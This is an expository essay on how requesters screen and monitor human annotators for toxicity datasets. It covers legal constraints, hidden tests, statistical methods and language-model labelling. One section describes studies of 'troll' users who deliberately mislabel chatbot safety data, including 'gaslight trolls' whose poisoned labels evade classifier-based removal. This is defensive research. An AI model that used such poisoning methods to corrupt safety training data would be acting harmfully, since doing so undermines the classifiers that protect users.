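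xAI reportedly instructed its annotators on what to look for, and the reports do not describe it screening out applicants for their views. Instructing annotators is in one way fairer to them than the proposed check. An annotator who disagrees with an instruction can follow it anyway or leave, whereas an applicant who fails a hidden test of attitudes gets no such choice.

But xAI could easily turn the instruction into a check by picking several chatbot answers that its whole team agreed were unambiguously "woke" and rejecting every applicant who did not label them that way. The procedure would be the same as in *CrowdWorkSheets*, so anyone who accepts one check but objects to the other needs a better reason than the team's agreement.

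Snoswell argues that every major AI system reflects its creator's worldview and that companies should be transparent about whose values they encode and why. This is a good principle, but transparency alone doesn't distinguish between the two checks, because it permits both as long as the teams publish what they did. A ban on passing the requester's values to annotators would rule out both checks, along with most toxicity labelling.

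A more promising principle separates how a text treats people from the opinions it expresses. A slur attacks people for belonging to a group and may drive them out of the conversation. "Woke ideology" is a loose name for a set of political opinions, which a person can express without insulting anyone. Under this principle, a requester may require annotators to recognise attacks on people, but may not reject them for failing to condemn a political position.

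Requesters collecting toxicity labels would have to follow the same principle. They could not use the white history month post, which many people would defend as an ordinary political complaint. They would also have to accept that a crude insult against white people or Christians is as good a check item as any other.

The principle is not neutral either, because people who believe that certain political positions are themselves attacks on a group will apply it differently. xAI might reply that it was trying to make Grok more accurate, not to punish a viewpoint. The principle at least gives both sides something to argue about other than which side is right.

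### Data protection and discrimination law

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and, where EU or member state law provides for it, scientific research.

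A requester's purpose can make an applicant's label for a tweet count as data about their politics, even though it is not obviously that kind of data. According to *What is special category data?*, guidance on the British version of the GDPR from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, data falls into the protected category if the organisation intends to infer something such as a political opinion from it, or to treat people differently because of such an inference. This applies however confident the organisation is that the inference is correct.

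The same ten tweets could therefore raise different legal questions depending on why the requester uses them. A test meant to identify white nationalists probably involves an inference about applicants' beliefs, while a test of whether they can apply a definition probably doesn't. Contempt for a group is not always a political opinion or a philosophical belief, so some cases will be unclear.

The ICO adds that organisations relying on inferences still have a duty not to use inaccurate data. A requester who labels everyone who fails the test as hateful would struggle to meet that duty. Getting explicit consent would also be awkward, because applicants would have to know that the requester was testing their beliefs, and most could then guess what to answer.

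The EU's test may be broader than the ICO's. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that Article 9 covers any data liable to reveal such information indirectly. The rules may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member governments had agreed a position on simplifying them.

Discrimination law in Great Britain also protects some philosophical beliefs. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010) explain that the person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty aspect of human life and be reasonably cogent and serious. It must also be "worthy of respect in a democratic society", compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

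A man named Thomas failed on the last requirement in his claim against a health service trust. The Employment Tribunals held that his English nationalism included anti-Islamic views and so could not be protected, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed his appeal in 2024. According to Employment Cases Update's *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust & Ors*, he remained free to hold his views but could not complain of discrimination because of them.

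The limit is narrower than the Thomas case may suggest, as the law firm Wrigleys (2024) notes that shocking and offensive beliefs may still qualify for protection. Murray (2024), in *The Grainger Test Challenged?*, thinks the case raises a question of principle about the last Grainger requirement.

The people with the best legal complaint may thus be those the check was never meant to catch. The law is unlikely to protect an applicant who wants to stir up hatred against Muslims, but it may well protect someone with a conservative religious belief about sexuality, who could fail an item such as the comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. The protection covers indirect as well as direct discrimination (Simpson, *Equality Act 2010*), so a test that such people fail more often than others could be a problem even if nobody intended it.

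It is unclear how far this protection extends to crowdsourced annotators. Simpson describes it as applying to employment and vocational training, and someone who takes a five-minute test on a platform is not obviously in either. The platform may pay the annotator while the requester sets the test, so it can be hard to say which would be the employer, and the two may be in different countries. Díaz and colleagues note that in the United States annotators on these platforms are independent contractors, which puts them outside the federal minimum wage law. Data protection rights do not depend on being an employee, so in Europe they may be more useful to an annotator than discrimination law.

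### What applicants are owed

A requester can do a good deal to make the check fairer, whatever the law requires. Most of it is cheap.

Before applicants start, the requester should tell them that the test has expected answers and contains offensive language, what happens if they fail, what records will be kept, and what the labels are for. Knowing the purpose of the labels can change their answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. Giving applicants this information may help a few bigots pass, but most could guess the expected answers anyway.

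Taking the test is work, and it is unpleasant if it involves reading slurs. The requester should pay everyone who finishes it, including those who fail, as Kummerfeld's objection to unpaid screening implies. Díaz and colleagues cite a report that annotators on crowdsourcing platforms do 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. In another study they cite, counting unpaid work reduced the median hourly wage on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83.

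*CrowdWorkSheets* also reports that 94% of these annotators have had work rejected or not been paid for it, often because the instructions were unclear. The requester should tell anyone who fails the check which answers differed from the expected ones and which part of the definition applied, without speculating about the person's beliefs. If applicants get a second attempt, the explanation can wait until after it.

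Applicants who fail the screen should be able to appeal by explaining their answers to someone who did not choose the items. That person could admit those who misread the scale and those with a good argument against the expected answer. If a fifth of those who fail the five-of-five rule in the example appealed, hearing the appeals would take about two hours, while reviewing everyone would take more than ten. The team could also use successful appeals to identify items to replace.

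Fleisig and colleagues recommend that dataset makers document how they selected annotators, any restrictions on taking part, any filtering, the limits they placed on acceptable answers and their reasons for discarding data. For an entry check, this documentation should include the pass mark and the items themselves, which the requester can release once the labelling is over. It should also include how many people applied, failed, appealed and won their appeals. *CrowdWorkSheets* has six questions about selecting annotators but none about how many people the screening turned away, and one could easily be added.

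## Checking annotators during the work

An annotator who knows which answers the requester expects can pass an entry check and then label however they like. The methods below all check annotators' work after they are admitted. To compare them, suppose an annotator passes the entry check and labels 400 comments. Forty are toxic, and twenty of those attack a group the annotator despises. The annotator marks these twenty "not toxic" and labels everything else correctly, so the work looks good, with 95% of the labels correct.

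### Hidden tests and repeated quizzes

The simplest method is to keep testing annotators as they work. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020), 588 annotators judged about 44,000 comments from a news site. They said whether each comment belonged in a healthy conversation and whether it was, for example, hostile or sarcastic. One comment in every batch of seven was a hidden test whose answer the team had already settled. An annotator's running accuracy on these tests was their trust score. If it fell below 78%, the team removed the annotator, discarded all their earlier labels and bought new ones.

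The team also weighted votes by trust score. Suppose that annotators with scores of 0.78, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 say a comment is hostile and one with a score of 1.00 says it isn't. The label is "hostile", with a confidence of 3.48/4.48, or 0.78. An unweighted vote would give 0.80. Weighting makes little difference once annotators with low scores have been removed.

The average annotator in this project gave about 415 judgements and so met roughly 60 hidden tests, far more than an entry check could reasonably include. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, allowing three misses in 30 toxic tests would exclude 44 of the 50 people with hateful views and only 3 of the other 950. But the people with hateful views would label hundreds of comments before they were caught, and the requester would have to pay to have those comments labelled again.

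Hidden tests are also harder to cheat on than an entry check, because annotators who don't know which comments are tests have to give every blatant insult the expected label to stay.

However, a single overall score would miss the annotator in the example. If the tests have the same mix of comments as the job, only 5% of them contain attacks on the despised group, and the annotator scores 95%. The requester needs more tests about each group and a separate score for each. Suppose that 60 tests include ten attacks on each of three groups and 30 harmless comments. The annotator misses all ten attacks on one group and still scores 83% overall, above the 78% threshold. A rule that allows no more than three misses per group would flag this annotator, but almost never someone who gets each test right 98% of the time.

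Annotators who mislabel only veiled attacks are harder to catch, because a fair test question needs a clear answer. Price and colleagues used very few test comments for their broadest question, whether a comment belonged in a healthy conversation, and chose only extreme ones, because they thought the question was too open-ended to justify excluding people over it.

Subtler tests are fair when annotators have a written rule to apply. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) asked annotators to mark the words in a post that broke a hate speech policy, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison. "Artists are parasites" contains both but breaks no rule, because the policy doesn't protect professions.

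Annotators had to pass a three-question quiz on a rule before labelling posts about it, and another after every 30 posts. In a pilot, most people who understood the task passed the quiz, and nobody passed without understanding it. Each batch of 30 also included two control posts, which were ordinary project posts with answers known from the pilot, so they could be as difficult as the rest of the work.

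An expert later reviewed half of the annotations and approved more than 90% in nearly every category. But the task gave annotators little opportunity to act on any hostility. For hateful posts, they already knew which rule the post broke and whom it targeted, and only had to mark the words that did so. The annotator in the example could have left those words unmarked, but the omission would have been easy to notice.

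#### Tests that ignore opinions

Many repeated checks test only attention, so a hostile annotator can pass them by reading carefully. *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on simulated dialogues about violence against women and girls, periodically told annotators to tick a particular line of dialogue. Anyone who missed more than two of these instructions could be excluded from the analysis.

For some projects, testing only attention is the right choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers. More than 3,600 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant. For example, the answers to a request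 for a school science essay might be an essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests was removed.

Each annotator did ten training tasks, which included about one attention test on average. Written explanations, the other main check, were probably more useful. Annotators had to explain their choices for every turn of conversation in training and for 28% of annotations afterwards, and auditors rated samples of these explanations. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 annotators.

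Requiring written reasons could also expose the annotator in the example, who would have to explain twenty times why an attack on the same group is harmless. Community Alignment's auditors checked for effort and did not judge opinions, but a toxicity project with a written definition could ask its auditors to look for reasons that contradict the definition.

When an annotator fails, the requester must decide which labels to discard. Price and colleagues discarded all of the annotator's labels, whereas the imaginary team that Díaz and colleagues describe discards only the failed batch. Discarding one batch makes sense if the annotator got tired, but not if they were hostile from the start, since their other batches may have passed only because those batches contained no tests about the relevant group.

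### Using a classifier to find bad labels

A requester can also search for suspicious labels without any test comments. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tried this for chatbots that learn from the public. The chatbots' users, who supplied messages and labelled them safe or unsafe, included "helpers" who labelled correctly and "trolls" who did not.

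The experiments used real messages with simulated trolls. Each run had 200 training messages from users who supplied about ten each, and half of the users were trolls. Three kinds of troll matter most here:

- Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls labelled everything safe.
- Gaslight trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

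To find the bad labels, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They split the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, they trained a classifier on all the other parts and had it predict the labels of the part left out.
3. In per-user removal, they discarded everything from any user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often.
4. In per-example removal, they discarded only the individual messages on which the label and the prediction disagreed.
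5. In combined removal, they discarded the worst users first and then the remaining suspicious messages.

They then trained a final classifier on what was left and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives its error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages so that guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
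|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combined removal worked well against standard and safe trolls. Against gaslight trolls, every kind of removal did worse than leaving the data alone.

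Gaslight trolls are hard to detect because the classifier learns what is suspicious from the same data it checks. Helpers supplied only ordinary messages, so every hard unsafe message came from a gaslight troll and was labelled "safe". The classifier therefore learns that these messages are safe, and it may also start to treat the helpers' labels as suspect. In the gaslight setting, only 29% of the messages that per-example removal picked out were ones the trolls had mislabelled, and it found only 12% of all the messages they mislabelled. Safe trolls are easier to detect because they also mislabel ordinary unsafe messages, which helpers label correctly.

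This does not explain why per-user removal had the highest error rate in the table in the gaslight setting, where it removed 63% of the troll data and nothing else. Ju and colleagues don't give a reason. The training sets were tiny, with perhaps ten correctly labelled unsafe messages in each, so the results may depend heavily on which messages were left.

The team also tried a softer user-based method on 527 messages people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. This method detected poor-quality messages better than one that judged each message alone. The result supports the idea that bad behaviour is concentrated among certain users, although the task was to find bad messages, not false labels.

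These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the classifier had 128 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and few annotation projects will ever have a pool that is half trolls. But the gaslight problem does not depend on the size of the classifier, because if all the labels on a certain kind of attack are wrong, there is no way to tell from the data.

Requesters have an advantage over chatbot developers because they choose who labels what. If they assign comments at random, other people besides the annotator in the example will label attacks on the despised group. Per-user removal would still miss this annotator, whose labels are 95% correct. Per-example removal could catch the twenty false labels if other annotators had labelled similar attacks correctly, but it would also tend to discard the label of the only annotator who recognised a coded slur.

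### When most annotators are trolls

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, points out that this kind of removal depends on having enough helpers. He borrows a different method, latent class analysis, from automated essay scoring, where several graders mark each essay and some are stricter than others. This statistical model sorts texts into two clusters using only the pattern of labels, and estimates how each person tends to label the texts in each cluster.

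If the clusters are A and B, the chance that a text belongs to A is

P(A) = π_A × L_A / (π_A × L_A + π_B × L_B)

where:

- π_A and π_B are the shares of all texts in each cluster.
- L_A and L_B are the chances of seeing the text's actual labels if it belonged to A or to B. Each is the product of the individual annotators' chances.

In Ilagan's illustration, 70% of texts are in cluster A. User 1 calls 91% of the texts in A safe and 14% of those in B. User 2 does roughly the opposite, calling 35% of A safe and 73% of B. If user 1 calls a text safe and user 2 calls it unsafe, the likelihood of those two labels is L_A = 0.91 × 0.65 for a text in A and L_B = 0.14 × 0.27 for a text in B, so the text belongs to A with a probability of 97%. If A is the safe cluster, user 2 is a troll who is wrong so predictably that their "unsafe" label makes the text more likely to be safe.

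The labels alone cannot show which cluster is safe, because a crowd of honest annotators with a few trolls produces the same pattern as a crowd of trolls with a few honest annotators, with the clusters swapped. Ilagan therefore assumes that the larger cluster is safe, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time.

He tested the method on simulated labels for 200 texts, each labelled by five of 50 users. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the same share of trolls answered at random, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote, because random labels contain no information about the right ones, however many there are.

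The assumption that the larger cluster is non-toxic is usually safe for ordinary comments, most of which are harmless. It could fail for a small batch or for a dataset deliberately filled with abuse. A few unambiguous items would identify the clusters more reliably. If nearly all the plainly toxic items are in cluster B, B is the toxic cluster, whatever its size. This is a good use for check items because it doesn't exclude any annotators.

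The method would partly compensate for the hostile annotator in the example. This person catches only half of the toxic comments, so their "not toxic" label is only twice as likely for a harmless comment as for a toxic one. For an annotator who catches 90% of toxic comments and never flags a harmless one, it is ten times as likely. The model would therefore give the hostile annotator's "not toxic" labels less weight, but it would do so for every comment, because it has no information that the errors concern one group.

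Treating consistent disagreement as a reversed right answer is useful with trolls, but it also carries a risk. If members of a minority honestly disagree with most annotators about many texts, the model may invert their labels, which is worse than ignoring them.

### Separate answers for separate groups

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to avoid this by allowing each text to have more than one correct label. Like MACE, their model assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label or spams, but it estimates a separate correct label for each subgroup of annotators, such as women and men. An annotator who agrees with their own subgroup looks competent even if the subgroup disagrees with everyone else.

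The main simulation had 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. They labelled 500 items with two possible answers, giving each item five labels. Ivey and colleagues varied how often the groups truly disagreed, from never to always, and the average rate of spam, from none to 25%. As disagreement grew, majority voting, MACE and the other standard methods became less accurate about the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

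The smaller a minority group is, the more labels each item needs. With 10% spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of annotators, using five labels per item. For a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15. Both work out to about one and a half minority labels per item on average. With five random labels and a 10% minority, 59% of items would get no minority label, so it is cheaper to assign minority annotators deliberately than to buy more labels from everyone.

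On real data, training on NUTMEG's labels produced better models of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is much closer to toxicity. Ivey and colleagues think the demographic groups did not differ systematically about what was offensive in that dataset. The simulations also assumed that everyone in a group shares one opinion, which favors the model and is less true of real people.

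NUTMEG would do little about the annotator in the example, because agreement on 95% of comments looks like competence and a few errors look like occasional spam. Other members of the same subgroup might outvote this person, but only if enough of them labeled the same comments. Ivey and colleagues suggest that requesters could instead group annotators by how they label, but people hostile to a certain group might then form their own subgroup, and NUTMEG would report their answer as one of the right ones. NUTMEG can separate a shared view from noise, but the requester still has to decide whether that view should count.

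#### Keeping everyone and reporting the difference

The requester can make that decision after the labelling. They can admit everyone who reads the comments, pay them all, give them an attitude questionnaire at the end, and publish the labels both with and without the annotators who score as hostile. Dataset users can then see how much the choice matters and reverse it.

The breakdown should cover more than hostility. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that conservative annotators labelled fewer posts as speculation but more as hate speech than other annotators did. Someone who saw only the combined labels would not know that they depended on who was recruited.

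This approach is fairer than exclusion and produces better evidence, but it depends on honest answers. Annotators who hide their views in the labels can also hide them in the questionnaire, although they have less reason to once the work is over and their pay is safe. The answers are sensitive personal data, and a detailed breakdown could identify people in small groups. Hostile labels also stay in the dataset, where a careless user may average them in with the rest. These drawbacks are acceptable in a study of opinion, but a requester who needs one label per comment for a moderation tool will still have to choose a version.

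### Language models as annotators

Some requesters avoid these problems by using a language model instead of hiring annotators. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents for each human label and a tenth of a cent for each label from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Boredom doesn't affect a model's labels, and nobody has to read abuse all day. But a model will also pass any check made of blatant insults, so such a check doesn't show how it labels everything else.

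Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with human annotators on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. For 7.6% of the comments, most annotators rated the comment toxic. The models answered the same four-level question as the annotators. The table compares two of Anthropic's models with a single human annotator, whom the researchers drew at random and checked against the majority of the others.

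| | Comments flagged as toxic | Agreement with the majority (kappa) | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 0.25 | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 27% | 0.23 | 75% | 23% |
| One human annotator | 10% | 0.43 | 60% | 7% |

The models caught more of the toxic comments than a single annotator did, but flagged roughly three times as many harmless ones. When Yue and Vance had the models rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd had, kappa rose to 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet, still below the single annotator's.

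Many of Haiku's errors were caused by the word "you" or similar words. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It flagged 12% of harmless comments that contained no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

The models are probably not noticing subtle rudeness that the annotators missed. Among comments in which no annotator found anything wrong, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person pronouns and 42.9% of those with four or more. Rewriting every "you" in the sample, with nothing else changed, reduced the share of harmless comments that Haiku flagged from 18.8% to 15.8%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so pronouns account for only part of the problem.

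A language model labels the whole dataset alone, so no other annotator can outvote its mistakes. Haiku tended to label comments containing "you" as toxic, and replies contain "you" more often the deeper they are in a thread. Toxicity therefore appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, whereas it fell slightly in the human labels. An entry check would have missed this bias unless its harmless items included polite comments addressed to someone.

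Using several models helps only with errors they don't share. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that a majority vote across different models did better than any single model. But all seven models that Yue and Vance tested flagged "you" too often, so a vote among them would keep that bias.

Other studies show that over-flagging is common but not universal. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched 86.4% of human labels for hate speech. It labeled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 270 that people had labeled hateful. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found the reverse with a Ministral model. Two researchers reviewed 1,874 conversations in which a second program had flagged the model's label as doubtful. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and only 14 from toxic to non-toxic.

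The wording of the question also matters. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it labelled 30.2% of comments as hostile. When they asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, the figure fell to 21.8%, almost the same as the 21.7% in their human-labelled test set. Classifiers trained on the model's labels outperformed those trained on human labels only when the model was asked the two questions.

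#### Whose judgement the model's labels express

When a person labels a comment, the requester can ask who they are and why they chose that label. No single person is responsible for a language model's label, because it depends on the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers during training, the company's policies and the requester's prompt. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

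This may not matter much in a prescriptive task, because the requester has written the rule and can test whether the model applies it as intended. It matters a great deal in a descriptive task, because the labels are supposed to be people's opinions and the model's answer is not any particular person's opinion.

Models also don't represent the public as a whole. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot answers they preferred, and compared the results with answers from 21 language models. In English, the models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The prompts were everyday requests rather than toxicity judgements, but there is little reason to expect models to show a wider range of views on toxicity. A requester who replaces a crowd with a model to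 avoid bigoted annotators also loses most of the legitimate disagreement.

People still have to check whether the model is right. Yue and Vance propose having them label a random sample and using the differences between their labels and the model's to correct the model's results. In the simplest version, if the model flags 22% of all comments and 22% of the sample, but people flag 8% of the sample, the corrected estimate is 8%. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. The method corrects totals and trends but doesn't change the model's labels on individual comments.

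The quality of the correction depends on the people who provide it, so their views matter more than they would in a large crowd. But a small sample makes careful labeling affordable. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, having ten annotators label each of 1,000 comments would cost about $830, and the requester could ask everyone who disagreed with the majority to explain why.
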